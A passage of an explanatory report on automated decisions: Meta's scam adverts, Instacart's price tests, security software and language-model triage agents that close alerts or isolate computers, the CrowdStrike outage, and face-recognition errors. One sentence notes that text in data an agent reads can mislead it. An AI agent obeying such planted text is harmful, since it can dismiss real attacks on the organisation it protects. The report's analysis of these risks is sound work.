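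Delays in human review sometimes helped scammers. When software flagged an advert bought through one of Meta's main Chinese agencies, the advert stayed up until a person checked it. This protected honest advertisers from software errors, but the check could take days or never happen, and Meta's staff noted that scammers could reach a huge audience in the meantime.

Meta estimated in late 2024 that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, and that users saw 15 billion high-risk scam adverts a day. Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but did not give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The number of reports could fall without a fall in scams, since people may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's safety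 staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

Checking advertisers' identities could reduce fraud without relying on a probability score. After Taiwan made these checks compulsory, Meta found in tests that they cut scam adverts by as much as 29% in places that required them. But the delivery software showed many of the blocked adverts to users in other countries instead. Meta estimated that checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. Stone said advertisers Meta considers verified now provide 70% of its revenue, and that other measures are more effective.

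### Lawsuits over scam adverts

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. In *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice calls the suit the first attempt by an attorney general to tackle fraud on Meta's platforms. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) sued in April, accusing Meta of misleading people in Washington, DC, about how safe its platforms were. Santa Clara County in California sued in May, alleging that Meta charges likely scammers more instead of banning them. Meta told CBS News (*Santa Clara County sues Meta in California*) that the claim relied on a report that distorted its motives. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*.

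Meta's main protection in the US is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally shields websites from liability for what other people post. Meta's own advertising tools may weaken that defence. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors say they lost more than $300 million after scammers impersonated a Bank of America executive. A federal judge let the case proceed because tools such as Advantage+ may have helped create the adverts, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. The judge has not decided whether Meta is liable. Eric Goldman, a law professor who studies Section 230, considers the ruling an outlier. In July 2026 another judge dismissed two similar cases because federal securities law overrode the investors' state-law claims, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta beats two class actions blaming its scam ads* (2026).

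On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission counted millions of scam adverts with billions of views in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Meta had named scam adverts as a risk in four annual reports, but the risk had stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

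Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Both figures cover only the adverts Meta removed, so neither shows how many it missed.

### Different prices for the same groceries

In September 2025, volunteers opened the US grocery app Instacart at the same time and put the same items from the same shop in their baskets. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes this experiment, which the think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran with the testing organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. It covered three Safeway and two Target shops. The researchers could use complete records from 193 of the 437 people who sent in prices.

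They found that 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied less, by about 7%, because few shoppers got the highest price on every item.

The researchers estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the more expensive baskets. If Instacart assigned prices at random, many families would sometimes get the cheaper ones.

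Some shoppers also saw different discounts on an item when its final price was the same for everyone. Everyone at one Safeway saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

Instacart said ten retailers took part in the tests and that it assigned shoppers to prices at random, without using personal data. The results are consistent with random assignment, as the researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, sex, race or income. With 193 volunteers, they would probably have noticed a large difference between groups but could have missed a small one. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge and had been testing how much to add.

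Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended all its item price tests on 22 December 2025. The company said families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time would now see the same prices, according to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*.

### From random tests to personal prices

In a random test, a shopper's price depends on chance. A personal price depends on data about the shopper, such as past purchases. A seller can use the first to work out the second. Suppose an item costs the shop $3, and the shop tries two prices on equal numbers of new and regular customers:

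| | Buyers at $4.00 | Profit | Buyers at $4.80 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new customers | 100 | $100 | 40 | $72 |
| 1,000 regular customers | 100 | $100 | 90 | $162 |

The shop does better at $4.80 if it has to charge everyone the same, with a total profit of $234. If it can charge new customers $4.00 and regular customers $4.80, it makes $262. The test treated both groups alike, but the shop can use the results to decide whom to charge more. According to Instacart's documentation, retailers could already target offers at new or existing customers, or at people near a competing shop. The company also told the researchers that food manufacturers may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

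New York passed a law in 2025 that covers only personal prices. With some exceptions, a company must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". A company testing prices truly at random would not need to display the notice. Shoppers cannot learn from the notice which data the company used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. EU consumer law has required online sellers to disclose automated personal prices since 2022.

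Other proposals would ban the practice. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2025 would prohibit individual prices based on personal data, except in loyalty schemes and other broad discounts, and would let consumers sue. Colorado's version stalled after businesses objected. California legislators narrowed a general ban to grocery shops that use personal information to raise prices, and the bill's sponsor then postponed it to 2026. In *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye (2026) presented the Instacart results to a United Nations working group on online consumer protection in February.

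### What consumers, researchers and regulators can observe

A shopper sees one price and a social media user sees one feed, so neither can tell what other people see. The Instacart study solved this problem by having many people check prices at the same time. Prices checked an hour apart would have been weaker evidence, because the shop might have changed them for everyone in between.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep a public archive of adverts that researchers can search. Each advert must stay there for a year after it last appears, with its content, who paid for it, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The archive does not have to include bids or the platform's estimates of how each user would respond, so researchers cannot use it to explain skewed ad delivery. If the platform removes an advert for being illegal or breaking its rules,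 the archive gives the reason but leaves out the content and the advertiser's name, which makes it hard to study the scams that a platform has caught.

Archive searches can also give a false impression of how common scams are. According to Reuters, Meta's staff worked out which words Japanese officials and others typed into its archive, ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts they found. Suppose 1,000 scam adverts are running and 100 match the usual search terms. After those 100 are deleted, the searches find none, but 900 are still running. Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the archive. The deletions did protect users from those adverts, but the searches stopped being a fair sample. A random selection from all current adverts would be a better test.

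The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers studying serious risks in the EU ask platforms for data that is not public. They apply through a national regulator, and the platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. Access has been difficult in practice, and the Commission has issued a separate preliminary finding about researchers' access to Meta's data, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*.

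Regulators can demand internal records. The Commission can require a platform to explain how its algorithms work, and its scam findings rest partly on Meta's answers. It could ask how many advertisers Meta had scored between 50% and 95%, and how many of them later proved to be fraudsters. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies in 2024 to describe their services for setting individual prices, but the Trump administration shelved the inquiry. If a regulator had ordered the records of each Instacart shopper's price assignment and the data the software used, it could have checked directly whether the assignment was random.

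## Security software that cuts off computers and accounts by itself

Many organisations run security software that can disconnect a computer or disable an account before anyone on the security team has looked at the evidence, a practice called automated containment. Agents built on language models have also started to sort security alerts and close the ones they classify as harmless. Employees will complain if the software locks them out of their accounts by mistake, but no such complaint reveals a real attack that an agent has dismissed as a false alarm.

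### From activity records to a locked account

The software starts with records of activity, such as logins, file changes and connections between computers. It can search them for known patterns, such as a file that matches known malware, or it can learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Pattern matching tends to miss new attacks. Flagging unusual activity can raise false alarms, because such activity is often innocent, as when an employee logs in from a new place while travelling or opens unfamiliar files after changing jobs.

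One odd login is weak evidence, so the software combines several signals and acts only if its confidence is high enough. In Defender, a security product from Microsoft, the software first groups related signals from computers, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident. It then works out which computers and accounts the attacker is using, and cuts them off in one of several ways:

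| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Blocks communication with a suspicious computer |
| Isolate a device | Blocks most of a computer's network traffic for a limited time, but leaves its link to security services open |
| Contain a user | Stops an account from logging in to protected computers or reaching their files, but leaves the account itself active |
| Disable a user | Suspends the account |

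Microsoft says it keeps its confidence in these actions at 99% or higher, based on data from real use. This is the vendor's own figure for how often the detectors are right when they flag an attack, so up to about 10 in every 1,000 containments could be wrong. Unlike the 99% in the earlier base-rate example, it already reflects how rare attacks are. It does not measure how many attacks the software misses.

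### Why the software does not wait for a person

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment, and it spreads quickly. D365 Hub's *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender* gives Microsoft's estimate that an analyst has less than 20 minutes to act once attackers start deploying ransomware. In one attack Microsoft describes, the attackers tried to encrypt computers about half an hour after they began, but Defender had already contained the account they were using. Microsoft chose the estimate and the example to promote its product, but few security teams could reliably investigate an alert that fast at night.

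The threshold for acting at once works like the lender's cut-off. Let A be the damage an attacker could do before a person stepped in, and W the cost of cutting off a harmless computer until somebody reconnects it. Immediate containment is worthwhile if p, the probability that the attack is real, is above W / (W + A). With invented figures:

| | Cost of a wrong action (W) | Damage prevented (A) | Act if p is above |
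|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $500 | $49,500 | 1% |
| Hospital server, analyst on duty | $300,000 | $100,000 | 75% |
| Hospital server, nobody on duty | $600,000 | $5,400,000 | 10% |

At night, a computer isolated by mistake stays cut off longer, but an attacker also has more time, so the threshold for isolation can fall. The figures leave out harm to patients, which could raise or lower it. A security team that required near-certainty before cutting off anything would let some attacks on ordinary laptops continue, even when stopping them was clearly worth the risk of a mistaken isolation.

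Defender lets administrators limit containment based on a computer's role, to protect critical systems, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities*. Customers can also exempt particular accounts and computers altogether, but Microsoft advises against this because it weakens the protection.

### What language-model agents do in security teams

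Some security teams, like the one in Illinois, get more alerts than they can read, and language-model agents can sort the alerts for them. *CORTEX* (2025) cites estimates of the share of alerts that are false alarms, ranging from 40–45% in industry reports to nearly 99% in some studies.

When an alert appears, Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent assigns it to itself, examines the evidence and writes an explanation of its verdict. It closes alerts that it classifies as false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the threat as real. The agent first handled emails that employees had reported as suspicious, and Microsoft (2026) has since extended it to some alerts about accounts and cloud services.

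Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms, so the agent may close most of what it reads. In one Microsoft customer story, a US hospital network saves nearly 200 hours a month this way. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* describes a similar agent that gathers evidence and gives a verdict but leaves the final decision to people. Google says customers respond 50% faster, but this figure also comes from the vendor.

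People usually still decide how to remove an attacker and when to reconnect a computer. In Defender, some other responses wait in a queue until staff approve or reject them. There is no standard list of which decisions are left to people. Addington (2026), in *The AI SOC's Hardest Year*, writes that some AI systems now isolate computers or end login sessions by themselves, and that isolating a workstation calls for much less authority than disabling an account that a live service depends on. Text in the data that an agent reads can also mislead it, which is another reason to limit what it may do alone.

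When an agent closes an alert, the investigation often ends there, and nobody else reviews the decision. Letting an agent close alerts but not respond to attacks is therefore less cautious than it looks, even though closing an alert doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

### How often the agents are right

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. They gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, one at a time, and each agent had to search the records for evidence before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. They tested five common agent designs using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They then built a new design in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides.

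*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 794 cases, averaging the results of ten runs. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave several models 135 alerts from two existing datasets.

| Test and system | Real attacks missed | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, best of the five common designs | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, new design | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 |
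| *SIR-Bench* | 14 of 475 | 85 of 319 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 55 | 7 of 80 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 55 | 34 of 80 |

The worst of the five common designs missed 70% of the attacks. The agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign of safety, though it may just mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. One design dismissed 98.6% of the real attacks when its searches found no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

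The new design did much better, but Tsegai and colleagues developed it after studying failures on the same alerts. The attack alerts also had little variety. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225, and neither rule fired on harmless activity in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 5 attacks, fewer than the new design missed. A security team wouldn't have known that in advance, but it makes the result weak evidence of how the design would handle other attacks.

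The agent in *SIR-Bench* missed few attacks but passed 27% of the false alarms on to analysts. In a real queue made up almost entirely of false alarms, analysts would still have to read more than a quarter of the alerts. The choice of model matters too, and current models may do better than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are both more than a year old.

Microsoft has run a randomised trial of its own email agent. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 outside analysts each judge 25 emails, some with the agent's help and some without. Bono then calculated how they would have done under the product's normal procedure, in which analysts see only the emails that the agent flags. Analysts with the agent would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute worked as those without it, and 83% of the gain came from the agent putting suspicious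 emails first and letting analysts skip the rest.

In its 2026 announcement, Microsoft turned this into a claim that the agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone, which the trial did not find. The share of malicious emails caught rose from 79% without the agent to 88% with it, in a sample on which the agent made no mistakes. When Bono added artificial mistakes to match the roughly 80% accuracy in Microsoft's internal measurements, the share was 70% with the agent, and the difference from working without it could have been due to chance.

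At that accuracy, the agent would wrongly close a substantial number of malicious emails. About 12% of the reported emails in Microsoft's sample were malicious, or 119 in every 1,000. An agent that caught 80% of them would close the other 24 as harmless. If 80% of the emails it flagged as malicious really were, it would close 881 of every 1,000 reported emails, and 2.7% of those would be malicious.

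### Wrong lockouts, deletions and suspensions

In April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been storing some users' login tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have stored only details about the tokens. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which set off false alerts that the users' passwords had leaked. The software that blocks risky accounts worked as intended but acted on these false alerts, and accounts at many organisations stopped working. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is a first-hand account by a user who got back in by resetting the password. Microsoft's service health page showed no problem in that user's organisation, and customers received differing explanations, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*.

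A year later, a Defender update labelled genuine root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware and removed some of them from Windows computers, as Underhill (2026) reported in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*. Computers use root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. The false warning led some users to assume that they had been hacked and to reinstall their operating systems, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026).

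Restoring a suspended account does not always restore its services immediately. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud automatically suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other businesses' applications. According to Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google restored access at 22:29 UTC, 19 minutes after Railway's monitoring first detected failures. But the disks, computers and network connections each had to recover separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours. It also spread to applications that Railway ran elsewhere, because they depended on a routing service hosted at Google.

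The suspension was part of a sweep against abuse such as cryptocurrency mining, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). TechRadar also learned that Google had warned affected users beforehand, but Railway says it received no warning.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A faulty update, not a wrong judgement about an attack, caused the largest recent failure of security software. CrowdStrike, a US company, sells Falcon, which monitors computers and blocks attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

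The update contained new rules for spotting suspicious communication between programs. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template for these rules, which listed 21 inputs, and Falcon, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon had never had to read it, but one of the new rules required a specific value. CrowdStrike's checking tool was built as if Falcon supplied all 21 inputs, so it approved the update. Falcon then tried to read a value beyond the end of its list. Because Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

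CrowdStrike normally released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these precautions covered the main software but not the rapid updates that defined what it should detect. A hospital running an older version could still receive the faulty file if that version dated from February 2024 or later.

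CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told Congress that AI did not decide to release the update, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). Meyers said that the company routinely sent out 10 to 12 such updates a day, and that this one went to all customers in a single session. The faulty file was also separate from Falcon's AI detection models.

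CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computers that had already crashed still had to be repaired by hand, one by one, according to Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They had already been scanning US hospitals' internet services to detect cyberattacks, and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. The scans detected only whether services were responding, so they could not show whether any patients were harmed.

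The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion (Pallardy, 2024, *What Did We Learn From CrowdStrike’s Congressional Hearing?*). Delta Air Lines says it lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights. A judge dismissed a shareholders' suit against CrowdStrike in January 2026, while Delta's case against the company continued (Reuters, 2026, *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage*).

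Organisations that run the same software can all fail at once, however carefully each one manages its computers. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected computers first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have waited longer for protection against new attacks, which is why security companies like to update everyone quickly. CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages and lets customers choose when to install them.

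Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure. Every few minutes, the company sends all its machines a file that updates a machine learning model for recognising bots. On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the file's size, and much of the network stopped working for about three hours. On an older part of the network, the software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots turned away real people.

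### Checks on automatic actions, and what they miss

Microsoft first tests new Defender detectors in audit mode, in which they record the actions they would have taken without taking them. Staff can then count the mistakes before a detector cuts off any customer's computer or account. After that, the company releases the detectors gradually. Audit mode shows whether a detector would have cut off a hospital server, but not how that would have affected the hospital.

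Once a detector is live, Defender logs each containment, and security staff can release the computer or account from the same screen. Text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) explains that they can also report a false detection to the vendor, whose researchers may correct it for every customer. Both remedies depend on someone noticing the mistake.

A security team has to search closed alerts for missed threats. In the email example, where 2.7% of closed emails are malicious, a random sample of 50 has about a 75% chance of including at least one malicious email. But the reviewer also has to recognise it. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent wrongly call an email harmless missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono concludes that having people recheck closed emails has little benefit. Hiding the agent's verdict from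 them might make the recheck more useful.

Sampling works much less well when attacks are rare. If 1 in 10,000 closed alerts is a real attack, a sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including one, and the team would have to recheck about 30,000 alerts for a 95% chance. A team that does find mistakes also needs a safe way to use them to adjust its detectors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no formal, auditable method for doing this without creating blind spots that attackers could exploit.

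Outsiders know even less, because companies rarely disclose when computers or accounts have been cut off by mistake. Microsoft gives a confidence level for Defender but not the number of computers and accounts it has wrongly cut off. Google issued no public statement explaining Railway's suspension, according to InfoQ (2026). Most known cases affected many organisations at once or a company willing to publish what happened to it. When a single laptop is isolated by mistake, the record usually stays in the employer's logs. A wrongly closed alert may be discovered only if the attack later causes visible damage and an investigator traces the damage back to that alert.

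## Cameras that flag faces and weapons

Shops, police forces and schools use software that analyses camera images and automatically alerts staff to a face on a watchlist or an object that looks like a gun. A person usually decides whether to search somebody, order them out or arrest them, but often has little information beyond the alert.

### From a face to an alert

The software finds a face in the image, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists. The software then compares the template with that of every face on the watchlist. One common measure treats two templates, a and b, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

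similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and near 0 if the faces have little in common. With a threshold of 0.6, anyone who scores 0.7 against a watchlist photo triggers an alert, whether or not they are the person in it.

Every extra face on the watchlist is another chance of a false match. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold, and let N be the number of faces on the list. A visitor who is not on the list avoids a match with any one entry with probability 1 − f, so the chance of at least one false match is:

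1 − (1 − f)^N

For a shop with 5,000 visitors a day and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, this gives:

| Faces on the watchlist | Chance of a false alert per visitor | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 476 |
| 50,000 | 39% | 1,967 |

Suppose the shop has 1,000 faces on its list and 10 of those people visit that day. If the system recognises 9 of them and also raises 50 false alerts, only 9 of its 59 alerts, or 15%, are right. Raising the threshold until the false match rate is 1 in 10 million would cut false alerts to one every two days, but the system would also miss more of the people on the list.

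The comparisons aren't independent, although the formula assumes they are. A visitor who resembles one person on the list may resemble several, and a blurry photo on the list can match hundreds of visitors. Most visitors therefore never trigger a false alert, and the alerts tend to fall on a few people who may trigger one every time they come in.

### What the US tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) uses two error rates that depend on the threshold and the size of the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that wrongly return a match for someone who is not in the database. It directly measures what the formula above estimates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches that miss someone who is in it.

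In 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Accuracy has kept improving. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's tests in August 2026. Its algorithm came first in searches of 12 million police mugshots and made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry, according to the trade publication asmag.

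Error rates also vary with age, sex and race. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* summarises these differences for both kinds of error in one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photos show the same person. Even small differences matter when the software compares each visitor with a whole watchlist. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 10,000 for another, software searching a watchlist of 1,000 people wrongly flags 1% of visitors from the first group and 9.5% from the second.

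IDEMIA's algorithm was in the top tier for fairness on false positives, but a buyer can't assume the same of another product or an older version. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that Britain's National Physical Laboratory found strong results for NEC and IDEMIA algorithms that police use, but disproportionate differences between groups for an old Cognitec algorithm.

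Mugshots and visa photos usually show a person facing the camera in even light, but people in a shop are walking, often looking down or wearing a hat, and the daylight changes. Watchlist photos from the same shop cameras may be just as poor. London's Metropolitan Police builds its watchlists mainly from custody photos because CCTV images are not accurate enough, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*.

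### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the allegations in the complaint (FTC, 2023).

Rite Aid's watchlist listed at least tens of thousands of people. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the photos indefinitely. Many came from CCTV or employees' phones. One employee told a supplier that most images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because much of the crime happened at night, when the pictures were worst.

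Employees received alerts on their phones with both photos and an instruction, usually to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the similarity score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold.

A few bad photos caused a large share of the problems. Rite Aid staff in the Bronx added one in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the company's total for the period. More than 99% of those alerts were across the country, in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of the alerts, and all of those were bad matches. Another photo produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores in five days. Removing the two photos would have prevented these alerts, but Rite Aid had no working procedure for finding such photos.

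Employees followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Comparing the two pictures should have exposed the error in another store, where employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave although the watchlist photo showed what they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

Black and Asian customers were more exposed to false alerts from Rite Aid's face recognition. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were also more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong.

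### When a match leads to an arrest

Detectives also use face recognition after a crime to search a large database for a face from a photo or video. NIST's 2019 report calls this mode "investigation" and sets the threshold at zero, so the software returns the closest faces, however weak the resemblance, even if the culprit isn't in the database.

In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used stolen identities to steal from banks. A search using Clearview AI software pointed to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away, and says she had never been to North Dakota. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July, and prosecutors did not drop the charges until 24 December. According to the lawsuit described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Lipps had lost her home and car by then.

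According to the lawsuit, detectives ran the photo from a fake identity card instead of the surveillance footage, and ignored that Lipps had a neck tattoo and the suspect did not. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*. In March 2026, Fargo officials acknowledged errors in the investigation.

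Robert Dillon's case in Florida began with grainy footage of a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. Facial recognition software listed Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a possible match. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, Dillon alleges in his lawsuit that the investigating officer treated the possible match as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application.

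Private watchlists can lead to arrests too. In September 2023, a facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger had several identity documents with a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with a photo. On a supervisor's advice, a police officer arrested him anyway to identify him by his fingerprints. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

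Nobody keeps an official count of such arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives at least nine documented US cases as of March 2026. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more. Both figures cover only cases that became public, and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says some police avoid recording their use of AI.

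A federal judge in Kentucky ruled on 6 November 2026 that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented a fraudulent cheque there. The judge refused to give the detective he is suing immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The case can go ahead, but the judge has not decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

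### Live face recognition in London

The Met mostly uses live face recognition from marked vans, with officers nearby to stop people. It made 962 arrests this way between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter were for offences involving violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on the technology, describes a case where the cameras picked out a convicted paedophile walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. Officers would have been unlikely to recognise him by chance.

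The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that year and raised 10 false alerts, or about 0.0003% of faces scanned. If each arrest followed a separate alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false, far better than in the shop example. With a watchlist of about 17,000 people, the size given in May 2026, the formula implies a false match rate of roughly 1 in 5 billion. Good custody photos and a strict threshold could help explain such a low rate. Neither the arrest total nor the false alert rate measures how many wanted people the cameras missed.

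Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more false alerts on Black people out of 10 about 5% of the time if that share was half, and about 0.2% of the time if it was 30%. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a list with many young Black men gives other young Black men more chances of a false match.

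None of the 10 false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was treated worse in February 2024, when the system matched him to a photo of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

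Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London. The cameras scanned 470,000 people and contributed to 173 arrests, with one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The arrests are solid evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because extra police patrols or a wider decline could also explain it.

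Civil liberties groups object to the errors, but they also argue that police should not check the identities of millions of people they have no reason to suspect, even if the software never made a mistake.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court, arguing that it left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court of Justice ruled against them on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The policy allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior approval.

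The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it broke the public sector equality duty, so the court did not rule on either point. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues stress that this makes the judgment narrow. A different challenge is still possible, for example over error rates for different ethnic groups. The claimants also planned to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

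### Face recognition in Australian hardware shops

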